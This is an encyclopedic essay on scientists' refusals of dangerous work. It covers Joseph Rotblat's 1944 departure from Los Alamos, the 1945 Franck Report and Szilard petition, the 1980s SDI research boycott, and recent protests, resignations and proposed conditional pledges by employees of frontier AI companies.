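# Scientists' refusal pledges, from the Manhattan Project to the SDI boycott and AI

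## What counts as a scientist's refusal

Since the Second World War, some scientists have refused to help build weapons or other technologies they thought too dangerous. A refusal here means declining work one is able to do, on grounds of conscience or public danger. It can be a private decision or a refusal pledge, which is a public promise, usually signed with others, not to do a named kind of work or not to take money for it. The history runs from the atomic bomb, through the American missile defence programme of the 1980s that critics called "Star Wars", to the companies that now build the most capable AI.

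In December 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where Allied scientists were designing the atomic bomb, because Germany had given up trying to build one. He went alone, and the laboratory's intelligence chief insisted that he tell nobody his reason. Rotblat and James Chadwick, the head of the British team, agreed on a cover story that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Four decades later thousands of American academics refused to work on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), popularly known as Star Wars. Unlike Rotblat, they could keep their posts, and they wanted as many people as possible to hear of their refusal. By 13 May 1986, Physics Today reported, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had pledged to do no SDI research, and a press conference in Washington publicised the total.

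### The bomb, the missile shield and the AI companies

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme, with British and Canadian help, that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. The US Army ran the project under General Leslie Groves, while universities employed many of the scientists under contract: the University of California at Los Alamos, and the University of Chicago at its Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab. Security officers kept files on the staff and tried to limit each worker to what they needed to know for the job. Objectors could therefore speak to cleared colleagues and a few officials, but not to newspapers or Congress as a whole. American aircraft dropped the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered.

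SDI began with a television address in March 1983, in which President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to find a defence against nuclear missiles. It became a large research programme. Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* put the proposal in 1985 at $26 billion over five years. A Pentagon office, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), ran the programme, and its Innovative Science and Technology (IST) branch sought university researchers. Academics therefore had a specific offer of money to turn down, and could refuse it publicly. The United States never built the shield Reagan had described. In 1993 the Clinton administration renamed SDIO and turned its work mainly towards defence against shorter-range missiles.

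Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are commercial employers in close competition. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints LinkedIn counts from July 2026 of 5,567 staff at Anthropic and more than 10,000 at each of the other two. Some employees object to military uses of the technology. Others fear superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and think that competition is pushing their employers towards it too fast. Staff owe their companies confidentiality, but they can voice alarm in public, which nobody at Los Alamos could do. Their pay often includes shares or options that they earn only by staying for a set time.

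### Five kinds of act

Scientists have objected to such projects in several ways, only some of which are properly called "refusal". The mildest is dissent from within, which means objecting to how a project is run or used while continuing to work on it. In June 1945 a committee of Met Lab scientists under James Franck sent Secretary of War Henry Stimson a report on the consequences of using the bomb. A later article in Physics Today connects the report with moral worry about attacking civilians. In June 1986 scientists from government and industrial laboratories set out their "serious concerns" about SDI in *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986). The largest recent example is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development,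 but did not promise to stop work.

Dissenters keep their salary and their access, and their risk depends on how their superiors react. In 1945 those superiors were the Army and the War Department. In 2026 some superiors also signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as Fortune (2026) reported, so the risk for many employees must have been slight. The audience also varies, from the handful of officials Franck's committee wrote for to the general public, who can read the AI employees' statement and most of their names.

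Declining to join a project is a refusal, though often an invisible one. The mathematician Norbert Wiener turned down work on the Manhattan Project (Bridger 2011, *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*). Scientists who decline lose nothing they already have, but they may give up a considerable opportunity. Victor Weisskopf, a refugee physicist who did join, asked in his memoir how he could have refused the chance to work with the best people in the country, for a country that had taken him in. Unless scientists publish their reasons for declining, the recruiter may be the only person who hears them, and the scientist may tell the recruiter only that they are busy.

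Resigning is a greater sacrifice, because the scientist gives up a post, an income and a circle of colleagues all at once. Rotblat also had to answer a dossier accusing him of being a Soviet spy. He refuted it, but according to The Independent the authorities forbade him to contact his former colleagues, and the United States kept him out until 1964. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his stock options would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026).

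Scientists who resign can partly control who learns of it. The chemist George Kistiakowsky helped design an "electronic barrier" for the Vietnam War, hoping it would calm the conflict, and resigned from government advising when commanders used the work for the opposite purpose. Bridger writes that he left quietly and confined his politics to letters to other scientists. Coxon posted his reasons on social media, where 100 million people saw them, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied while working there that Coxon was correct. People can evidently agree about a danger but disagree about whether to keep working, so whether someone stays or leaves is not a reliable guide to what they believe.

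A refusal pledge puts a scientist's decision in a public document. The main SDI text, which the American Physical Society (APS) reproduces in its ethics teaching material, committed signers "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". A professor whose laboratory could have run on Pentagon grants gave up real money by signing. APS's *Interface with the Public* describes a different case, a new graduate student whose adviser already holds a National Science Foundation grant. The student won't need to apply for funds for years, and the society asks whether it is misleading to renounce money that one was never going to seek. The purpose of signing was publicity, since physicists who only wanted to avoid SDI money could have done so silently, as the society also points out.

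In a conditional pledge, a scientist promises to stop work only if enough others make the same promise. The 2026 essay *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* drafts one for AI researchers. Each signer would agree to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months, provided that at least N employees of each frontier company signed too. The essay leaves both numbers open. Signers could take unpaid leave, walk out, or keep coming to work but do only safety work. A website would verify where signers worked, publish a running total for each company without naming the company, and keep signers' names secret until the condition was met.

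Until that moment, signing would have no consequences for a signer unless names leaked, though the essay's author concedes that there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address. Afterwards, a signer could lose their job. A foreign researcher in the United States on an H-1B work visa could also lose the right to stay, since they would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The author was not in a position to organise the pledge and offered the design to anyone who would.

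Philosophers' terms for refusal fit these cases only loosely. John Rawls used "conscientious refusal" for noncompliance with "a more or less direct legal injunction or administrative order", according to *Conscientious refusal* (2015), an entry in a reference work on his thought. But no law obliged a professor to apply for SDI grants, and Rotblat asked for permission to leave and got it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* describes a more useful contrast. On a common view, conscientious objectors want to preserve their own integrity, while people who practise civil disobedience address the public and want reform. The entry adds that when many people object at once, the combined effect can come close to public protest. The success of a refusal should be judged differently depending on whether its aim was integrity or reform.

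### Four routes to influence

A refusal meant to change something has to work through an employer, a legislature, a profession, or a hesitant colleague. The most direct route is to withhold scarce labour. If a project needs a skill that few people have, and enough of them stay away, the work slows or stops. This is the only one of the four routes that works even if nobody knows the refuser's motive, so it was the only one open to Rotblat while he kept silent. Its effect depends on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the work if one person refused. A reader of the conditional-pledge essay objected that AI progress might depend more on the amount of computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that companies still need their researchers and a walkout would slow them, but allowed that researchers may not have this power for much longer.

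Refusal can also inform the public or legislators that experts distrust a project. Few members of Congress could judge for themselves whether lasers in orbit would stop a missile, and the participation of famous universities looked like an endorsement. The SDI pledge argued that taking part would lend an institution's name to a doubtful programme just when its backers wanted such names to win votes in Congress. Princeton signers hoped to create the impression that the scientific community did not support SDI, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*. *Statement on Star Wars* (Thompson, Lawler and colleagues, 1985), a version of the pledge by eight Berkeley computer scientists, likewise named the public and Congress as the people they meant to persuade. The same reasoning applies to scientists who stay, and *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*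 suggests that the public probably takes AI researchers' continued work as a sign that the risks cannot be so grave.

To a legislator, a refusal is better evidence of sincere alarm if the scientist gives something up by refusing, which is why the graduate student's signature is a real difficulty for the SDI pledge. Even sincere alarm doesn't show expertise. A scientist who had studied missile defence and one who simply disliked Reagan's foreign policy could sign the same SDI pledge. The APS asks whether readers will take a petition as professional opinion or as the politics of a group of professionals, and warns that physicists who blur the two may lose the trust that gives their professional opinion weight.

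Third, a refusal can change what colleagues regard as acceptable. Weisskopf recalled that early misgivings at Los Alamos faded as the daily work absorbed people, and that after Germany's defeat the thought of quitting did not cross his mind. A refusal that colleagues know about can make quitting an option they consider. The conditional pledge was modelled on a recent case in biology, in which synthetic biologists agreed to halt work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, although they had pioneered the field. This kind of influence is slow and hard to measure, but it would show in what students choose to work on and which grants a department thinks respectable.

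The last route is to help people who agree with the refuser but are afraid to act alone. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalled scientists at Los Alamos who thought the project should have ended once the German threat was gone, but who feared that an individual stand would damage their careers. A long list of names makes it harder to punish any one signer, and a conditional pledge goes further by sparing everyone the risk of being first. A union contract could offer similar protection. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reported in December that employees at Google DeepMind's London office are to vote on a union that would cover 1,200 people. Its organisers want the right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds. If this route is working, refusals should come in clusters, with a jump once enough people have joined for refusing to seem safe.

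### Refusing in order not to take part

Some refusers aim only or mainly to avoid complicity, meaning a share in a wrong that others commit. They can achieve this without having any effect on the world. A physicist who leaves a bomb project for this reason has succeeded on the day of leaving, even if the bomb is finished on schedule.

Philosophers dispute whether the aim makes sense when one's own work would change nothing. Christopher Kutz holds that a person who intentionally takes part in a joint wrong is accountable for it "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Pauer-Studer 2018). On that view, a junior physicist at Los Alamos shares accountability for what the bomb did, even if Groves could easily have found another. In *Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2007) instead bases accountability on causal contribution. He starts from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that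 lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through me, and argues that a wrong cannot come through someone who made no causal contribution to it. In his account, accomplices make a difference through what the main wrongdoers do. The physicist's calculations would then matter morally because they contributed to a weapon that other people used, and merely belonging to the project would not be enough.

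An older complaint is that the whole motive is self-indulgent. If what matters is that fewer people die, it seems squeamish to care so much about who does the killing. Gardner leans toward that side, with those who think everyone has equal reason to prevent a wrong, whoever commits it. But he also sees a practical reason to start with oneself, because people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's. Rotblat pursued both aims in turn. After the war he moved into medical physics because he wanted to decide for himself how his work would be used, and he then spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons.

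## Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos, 1944

Joseph Rotblat's departure is the best-known refusal of the Manhattan Project, and nearly all the evidence about his reasons comes from Rotblat himself. He published them in 1985, aged 76, in "Leaving the Bomb Project", an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Even Mitchell, who was editing the antinuclear magazine Nuclear Times when the essay appeared, recalled in *The Physicist Who Quit Los Alamos, on Principle* (2023) that he had never heard of its author. Rotblat had not wanted to discuss his departure. He told the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989 that he wrote the essay only because John Holdren, of the Bulletin's board, would do him a favour only if he wrote it (*Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History).

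### A bomb to deter a bomb

Rotblat was a Polish experimental physicist who specialised in neutrons. Early in 1939, in Warsaw, he found that a uranium nucleus gives off neutrons when it splits. Those neutrons could split further nuclei, and he calculated that the resulting chain reaction might take less than a microsecond, which would cause an enormous explosion. In a passage quoted by The Independent, he wrote that his first reflex was to put the idea out of his mind, "like a person trying to ignore the first symptoms of a fatal disease".

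That spring he moved to Liverpool to work under James Chadwick. In August he went back to Poland and asked his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether he should work on a bomb. Wertenstein could find nothing wrong with the physics. He said he would not do such work himself, but that Rotblat had to follow his own conscience. Days after Rotblat returned to England, Germany invaded Poland, and the speed of the conquest persuaded him to go to Chadwick with a plan for experiments.

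In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, Rotblat explained how he had quieted his conscience. He reasoned that if Hitler had a bomb, only the threat of retaliation in kind would stop him from using it, so the Allies needed one too, to prevent either side from using theirs. He believed that most of the scientists who started the work thought the same way. This reason for building the bomb would no longer apply if Germany turned out not to have one.

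### From Groves's remark to the request

Rotblat reached Los Alamos early in 1944 with the British team. He was still a Polish citizen, having refused the British nationality that other refugee physicists accepted because he meant to go home after the war. General Groves admitted him as an exception at Chadwick's request. Rotblat lodged with the Chadwicks, and Groves often came to dinner there when he visited. Rotblat wrote that at one dinner in March, Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though he did not claim to remember the exact words. To Rotblat, the remark felt like the betrayal of an ally that was losing thousands of soldiers every day fighting Germany. He told Sherwin that nobody at the table pursued it, and that he thought he might have repeated it to one colleague, the physicist Martin Deutsch.

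Rotblat stayed for about eight more months. Niels Bohr, who used to come to his room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news, warned him of a nuclear arms race between East and West. Rotblat also saw how much money, labour and industry the Americans needed for the bomb, and he doubted that Germany could match that during a war. But he could not rule out a German short cut, so he kept working.

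Late in 1944 Chadwick told Rotblat of intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and within days Rotblat asked to leave. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who questioned him by e-mail shortly before Rotblat's death, reported in The New York Review of Books that Groves's remark had shocked Rotblat but the news about Germany had made him go. The 1985 essay also gives more weight to the news about Germany. Some retellings obscure this. Physics World, for example, says Rotblat resigned "shortly afterwards", which suggests that the dinner led almost directly to his resignation.

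Chadwick disagreed with Rotblat's reasons and warned that the request would cause trouble with the Americans. When he took the request to Captain Peer de Silva, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, de Silva produced a thick dossier on Rotblat. According to the agents' reports, Rotblat had arranged with a contact in Santa Fe to fly from England and parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He had in fact been visiting a woman in Santa Fe. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* identifies her as Elspeth Bobbs. Rotblat wrote that it was "a great relaxation" to talk to someone outside the project and that they never discussed the bomb, in an unpublished article excerpted in The Independent's *Sir Joseph Rotblat*. Chadwick had approved the visits, but they broke a security rule, which made the accusation dangerous.

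The agents had included dates and places in the dossier, so Rotblat could show that he had been elsewhere. De Silva conceded that the dossier was worthless, but Bernstein reported that security officials threatened to arrest Rotblat if he told colleagues why he was leaving. His colleagues gave him a farewell party, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

### How far the account holds up

Rotblat's memory for detail was imperfect. In 1989 he dated his arrival at Los Alamos to January 1944, but the historian Stan Norris, in a comment on Wellerstein's article *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012), pointed out that Groves's appointment book has Rotblat in Washington on 25 February. Rotblat's accounts of the dinner also differ. In the essay, subduing the Soviets was the "real purpose" of the bomb, but in the interview with Sherwin it was only one purpose. He also wrote that a box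 with all his documents disappeared on the train to New York, yet many of his Los Alamos papers survive in an archive in Cambridge.

The dinner itself is credible. Norris found that Groves visited Los Alamos twice that March, and thought the dinner more likely took place during the visit of 25–29 March. Groves testified under oath in 1954 that, from about two weeks after he took charge, he had never doubted "but that Russia was our enemy". That supports the substance of the remark, though Rotblat could have read the testimony in the three decades before he wrote his essay. The historian Barton Bernstein questioned Rotblat's memory. Andrew Brown, Rotblat's biographer, suggested that Groves might have been testing the loyalty of a foreigner. Wellerstein thought the remark plausible but found the story a little "too perfect".

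It is harder to establish when Rotblat learned that there was no German bomb. He told Sherwin that Chadwick brought the news in October 1944. This surprised Sherwin, because the Alsos mission, the American team sent to investigate German nuclear work, had not yet found its main evidence. Its members reached Strasbourg in November, as soon as Allied troops had entered the city, according to HistoryNet. By that month their scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. Norris wrote that Groves himself became convinced at the end of November or the start of December, and that he tried to limit the spread of the news to keep the scientists working.

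Rotblat stood by his account. He answered that Alsos had supplied the direct evidence, but that intelligence officers had known something earlier, and that Chadwick used to tell him things other scientists did not hear. Before the Normandy landings, for example, Chadwick had asked him whether strange German constructions on the Channel coast could be meant for bombarding London with radioactive material. Rotblat calculated that the Germans could not make enough of it. The British may indeed have had an early source. The conference abstract *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* describes Arnold Kramish's claim that Paul Rosbaud, a spy for British intelligence, reported Germany's decision to give up on a bomb, but it also describes Kramish's revelations as thinly documented. The October date is therefore possible, but the evidence for it is Rotblat's own account.

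The month in which Rotblat asked to leave matters because Brown has argued that the British partly pushed him out. According to Wellerstein's report of a talk by Brown, several French scientists who had worked on the project in Canada wanted to return to liberated Paris and see their former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Communist. Groves objected, and a diplomatic row followed between Washington and London. Chadwick could simplify his position by removing anyone who was not British from his team, which meant Rotblat. Wellerstein dates the surfacing of the row to December 1944. If Rotblat asked to leave in October, he had decided before the row began, and it can only have made his release easier. Brown's explanation is more plausible if he asked in late November or December. However, Rotblat remembered Chadwick trying to dissuade him, which counts against it.

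Chadwick had another reason to let Rotblat go. According to *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025), Chadwick saw "very obvious advantages" in having him back in Liverpool, because Rotblat knew more than anyone then in England about running a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. Rotblat also had reasons of his own. His wife, Tola, had been too ill to travel with him in August 1939, and her last letter dated from that December. The cover story that he was worried about her was partly true. When he first told his story, he also warned readers that he was leaving out personal elements that might be important.

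None of this gives good reason to doubt that conscience moved him. He had worried about the bomb since 1939, and if he had only wanted to go home, he could have used the story about his wife from the start, without first telling Chadwick something that would annoy the Americans. But conscience was probably not his only reason, and Chadwick's interests may have made it easier for him to follow his conscience. Brown now calls the circumstances "far more complicated than the moralistic account" that Rotblat wrote, "but no less noble".

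### Was he the only one?

Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos for reasons of conscience before the bomb was finished. Many writers state flatly that no other scientist left the project on moral grounds, but Jeremy Bernstein added "as far as I know". His caution is right, because the authorities ordered Rotblat to hide his reason and he kept it out of print for forty years. Another scientist could have left under a similar cover story and never written about it.

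The claim also covers only people who had joined the project. Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb*, a review of Brown's biography, names Max Born and Lise Meitner among the leading physicists who refused any part in the wartime work. Some accounts date Rotblat's departure too late. Bridger presents him as the exception among scientists who carried on after Germany's surrender, but he had sailed more than four months before it.

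### Why the others stayed

After Rotblat announced that he was leaving, he could not ask colleagues why they were staying, so his explanation draws on earlier conversations and many later ones. The reason he heard most often was curiosity. People wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate over the bomb's use should wait until after the test at Alamogordo, New Mexico. Others wanted to put off that debate until peacetime, because they accepted that the bomb could save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed with him but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all of them part of a minority with a social conscience, and thought that most of the staff were content to let others decide how to use their work.

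In later accounts, Rotblat gave more weight to the war itself. He told the National Security Archive that news of Japanese cruelty to prisoners had changed many people's view of the bomb, and that this war psychology probably affected even Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director. In Physics Today in 2001, he said inertia was a large part of the explanation.

Victor Weisskopf's memoir, which Bridger quotes, is better evidence on this point, since he was one of those who stayed. He and some colleagues had secretly hoped that the technical difficulties would be "insurmountable". Looking back, he was often disappointed that he had not thought of quitting when Germany surrendered, and he blamed the scientists' attachment to their task. Most of the motives on Rotblat's list are arguments for staying, given by people who have at least considered leaving, but Weisskopf did not remember considering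 it. He might have done so if a colleague had resigned openly, but Rotblat, the one man who resigned, had been prevented by security from explaining why.

Rotblat also had an unusually clear moment at which to decide. Wellerstein, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes the project's shift from deterring Germany to striking Japan as gradual, but Rotblat could date the end of his own reason for working to a conversation with Chadwick. He told Sherwin that he also felt a special responsibility because he had helped to start the British work instead of being recruited to it. Colleagues without his contacts had less information in the autumn of 1944. They no longer lacked it after Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, but by then the test was only ten weeks away.

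### What his departure changed

His absence did not visibly slow the bomb. His main task had been to measure the gamma rays that accompany fission, in a cyclotron group that carried on without him. The laboratory tested a bomb less than seven months after he sailed. Los Alamos could replace him more easily than Liverpool could. His resignation also could not sway officials, the public or hesitant colleagues, since almost nobody knew the reason for it. The essay appeared four decades later, as American academics were beginning to organise against SDI, too late to influence anyone deciding whether to stay at Los Alamos.

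Rotblat continued to work in nuclear physics after leaving Los Alamos. In Liverpool, Chadwick wanted him to revive the department and collate the data that British scientists were bringing home from the Manhattan Project. According to Brown, Rotblat spent several years teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would join the British atomic programme, so he was indirectly helping to prepare people for work on a British bomb.

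Rotblat made a sharper break after Hiroshima, when he resolved to campaign against nuclear weapons and move into medical physics. He had learned earlier in 1945 that the Nazis had murdered Tola, and the news of the bombings deepened his despair. The move took until 1950, when he became a professor at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London. Chadwick had told him that he was close to election to the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and that accepting the hospital post would end his chances. "He was right," Rotblat told Brown in 1994. The society elected him the following year, at 86, after the physicist Rudolf Peierls took up his case.

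Medical physics then helped make him an effective campaigner. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini atoll showered a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, with radioactive dust. Rotblat explained the new weapon on BBC television, where he impressed another guest, the philosopher Bertrand Russell. A few months later, at a conference on the biology of radiation, he met a Japanese scientist who had analysed the dust. Rotblat concluded from its composition that most of the bomb's energy had come from splitting uranium. The weapon was therefore far dirtier than the public had been told, and he published his finding despite official opposition.

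Russell and Albert Einstein drew up a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. Rotblat was one of its eleven signatories, and he chaired the London press conference at which Russell released it in July 1955. The manifesto called for a conference of scientists, and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for one in his home town of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. It became the first of a series at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War could meet. Rotblat ran the Pugwash organisation as secretary-general until 1973. British officials at first suspected a Communist front but came to regard the meetings as respectable. Admirers credit Pugwash with preparing the ground for the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 and several later arms treaties, though governments negotiated those treaties and Pugwash's contribution is hard to measure. A Times Higher Education reviewer of Brown's biography of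 Rotblat, *Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience* (2012), thought that Rotblat had influenced governments on disarmament, but that Pugwash was "sometimes poorly led". Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

Rotblat's resignation mattered more as an early step in a change of life that Hiroshima completed than as the cause of all that followed. Former colleagues who had stayed on the Manhattan Project joined him at Pugwash, and one of them, Bernard Feld, later led the movement. In 1955 the public did not yet know that Rotblat had quit Los Alamos, and listened to him because he understood radiation.

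Rotblat wrote in 1985 that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would behave differently in a similar situation, because moral ideas "seem to get thrown overboard once military action starts". In his 1995 Nobel lecture, he proposed a voluntary oath for scientists, modelled on the Hippocratic Oath. He thought it would be most valuable to young scientists starting their careers.

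## The Franck Report and the Szilard petition, 1945

In June and July 1945, half a year after Rotblat left Los Alamos, scientists at the Met Lab in Chicago tried to stop the United States from dropping an atomic bomb on a Japanese city without warning. They made their case in the Franck Report and the Szilard petition, but they went on working and never threatened to stop. At least one of them, Seaborg, a chemist who helped write the report, never regretted building the bomb. He said in a later interview that young people who thought the bomb a mistake had not lived through the time when its makers believed they were losing a race with Hitler.

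By 1945, scientists at the Met Lab in Chicago had more time than those at Los Alamos to think about what would follow the war. They had built the first reactor, designed the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State and worked out how to extract the plutonium. Most of that work was over, so the Army also had little urgent need for their labour.

James Franck, who led the Met Lab's chemistry division, was a German physicist and Nobel laureate. In the First World War he had served in Germany's poison-gas programme, first at the front and then testing gas masks. In 1933 he publicly resigned his chair at Göttingen when the Nazis dismissed Jewish officials, although the law exempted him as a veteran. His grandson, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2010), reports that when Arthur Compton, the Met Lab's director, asked Franck to join, Franck set the condition that if the United States got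 the bomb first, he could put his views on its use to someone at the highest level of policymaking. Von Hippel's source is a 1965 history by Alice Kimball Smith, not a record from the time. The account is consistent with Compton's behaviour in June 1945, when he went with Franck to Washington to deliver a report that he disagreed with.

### Seven authors and their argument

Franck's committee was responding to a decision that officials had nearly made. The Interim Committee, a mostly civilian group under Secretary of War Henry Stimson that advised President Truman on the bomb, met on 31 May and 1 June. Its members favoured using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning, against a war plant surrounded by workers' houses. Compton's briefing to the Met Lab staff on 2 June set off "a flurry of activity", according to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. Franck wrote a first draft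 on 5 June. The next day Compton set up six panels on the postwar implications of atomic energy and put Franck in charge of the one on social and political questions.

The other six members were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Leo Szilard. Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and drafted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to atomic power. Rabinowitch wrote most of the report, and later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan. The committee finished the report on 11 June.

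Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* that secrecy would not preserve the American monopoly on the bomb for long. The basic science was common knowledge, and Soviet physicists understood it well enough to repeat the American work within a few years. The United States could not control the world's uranium either, because a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had some. American industry could build more and better bombs than any other country's, but a bigger stockpile would not protect American cities from surprise attack. An enemy could hide bombs there beforehand and explode them all at once.

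The committee therefore expected an arms race to begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" that the weapon existed, unless governments agreed to control it. It guessed that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level. The only other protection it could suggest was to scatter the country's essential industries and the people of its big cities.

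The committee argued that a surprise attack on Japan would damage the trust needed for an international agreement on the bomb. It thought that every great power had reason to want an agreement and that only mistrust stood in the way. If the United States secretly built such an indiscriminate weapon and used it without notice, other governments were unlikely to believe American proposals to abolish it. The committee considered the military gain doubtful by comparison, because ordinary bombing would already have burned most of Japan's major cities. It proposed instead to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations, then the name of the wartime alliance. It did not rule out using the bomb on Japan afterwards, if the allies and the American public approved.

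This advice was for officials who believed that international control was possible. If they did not, the committee thought even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start the arms race early. In that case, it recommended that the United States keep the bomb secret and extend its lead while other countries were still unsure whether such a weapon worked. The committee opposed a surprise attack in either case. For a treaty, it suggested rationing uranium ore or tracking every pound of uranium mined, with inspectors to check.

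Very little of the Franck committee's argument was moral. The committee mentioned "humanitarian considerations" mainly to point out that its case for delay did not depend on them.

### From Chicago to Stimson's office

Franck, Compton and Compton's deputy, Norman Hilberry, tried to hand the report to Stimson in Washington on 12 June but did not see him. Von Hippel writes that Stimson was out of town, but according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), he was in the capital and an aide lied to Franck about it. They left the report with Stimson's staff. In a covering note, Compton urged Stimson to study it but objected that the committee had not considered how many lives the bomb might save, or that the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next war unless someone used the bomb in this one.

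The Interim Committee took technical advice from a Scientific Panel of four project leaders: Compton, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), dated 16 June, the panel acknowledged that scientists disagreed but sided with those who wanted to use the bomb at once. "We can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war," they wrote. They also recommended telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it. Although they had given an opinion on military use, they disclaimed any special competence in political and military problems.

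The panel had not answered the question that Franck's committee raised. Yoshida and von Hippel point out in *Why the United States Did Not Demonstrate the Bomb's Power* (2016) that Franck wanted to show the allies the bomb to prepare for arms control, whereas the panel asked only whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. The panel had a reasonable case on that narrower question. A night explosion over Tokyo Bay would have faded to a tenth of its peak brightness in about eight seconds, few officials would have seen it, and it would have left no lasting evidence. But Yoshida and von Hippel think a bomb on a forest near Tokyo, felling and burning trees over an area three kilometres across, might have done as much to end the war as destroying two distant cities.

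It is unclear whether the panel was replying to the report. Yoshida and von Hippel write that Stimson asked for the panel's view after he received the report, but in an earlier article von Hippel dates the request to 31 May, when Compton raised the idea of a demonstration with the Interim Committee. If the 31 May date is right, the panel's answer is not evidence that Stimson had looked at the report.

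On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its advice to use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. It also recommended that Truman tell Stalin about the atomic project at the coming Allied conference, as many of the dissenting scientists wished. One member, Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, changed his mind and wrote on 27 June that Japan should have some preliminary warning. Like the scientists' report, his dissent had no effect.

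No one has established that Stimson read the report, but he very probably knew what was in it. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr 2005), a collection of government documents, describes a memorandum to Stimson from his assistant, George Harrison, dated 26 June, almost six weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima. Harrison reminded Stimson of the scientists' objections and summarised the report's basic arguments.

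### The Szilard petition

Szilard wanted to present the President with the moral argument that the Franck Report had mostly left out. His first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, dated 3 July, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all "in the present phase of the war". It gathered 59 signatures at the Met Lab.

Szilard did not expect the petition to sway Truman, but he thought it worth signing anyway, partly as a matter of integrity. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, which he sent to colleagues at other sites, he wrote that scientists should go on record however small their chance of influencing events. He pointed out that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though Germans who protested would have risked their lives. Manhattan Project scientists risked only displeasing the people in charge.

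Szilard softened the text to win more support. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), the final version of 17 July, accepted that atomic attacks might be effective warfare. The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had knowingly refused them. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities himself before deciding. They warned that the first nation to use the bomb might be "opening the door to an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale".

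Seventy people at the Met Lab, including Szilard, signed the petition. They ranged from Eugene Wigner, who had led the design of the Hanford reactors, to junior chemists and a technician. Szilard and Nickson were the only members of Franck's committee who signed.

Wigner took a copy of the petition to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project had another large laboratory. Gest, who signed there, later searched the archives and reported in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that he had counted at least 67 names on an Oak Ridge version, which called for a demonstration of the bomb. He put the total for all the versions in the file at about 152. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate the petition.

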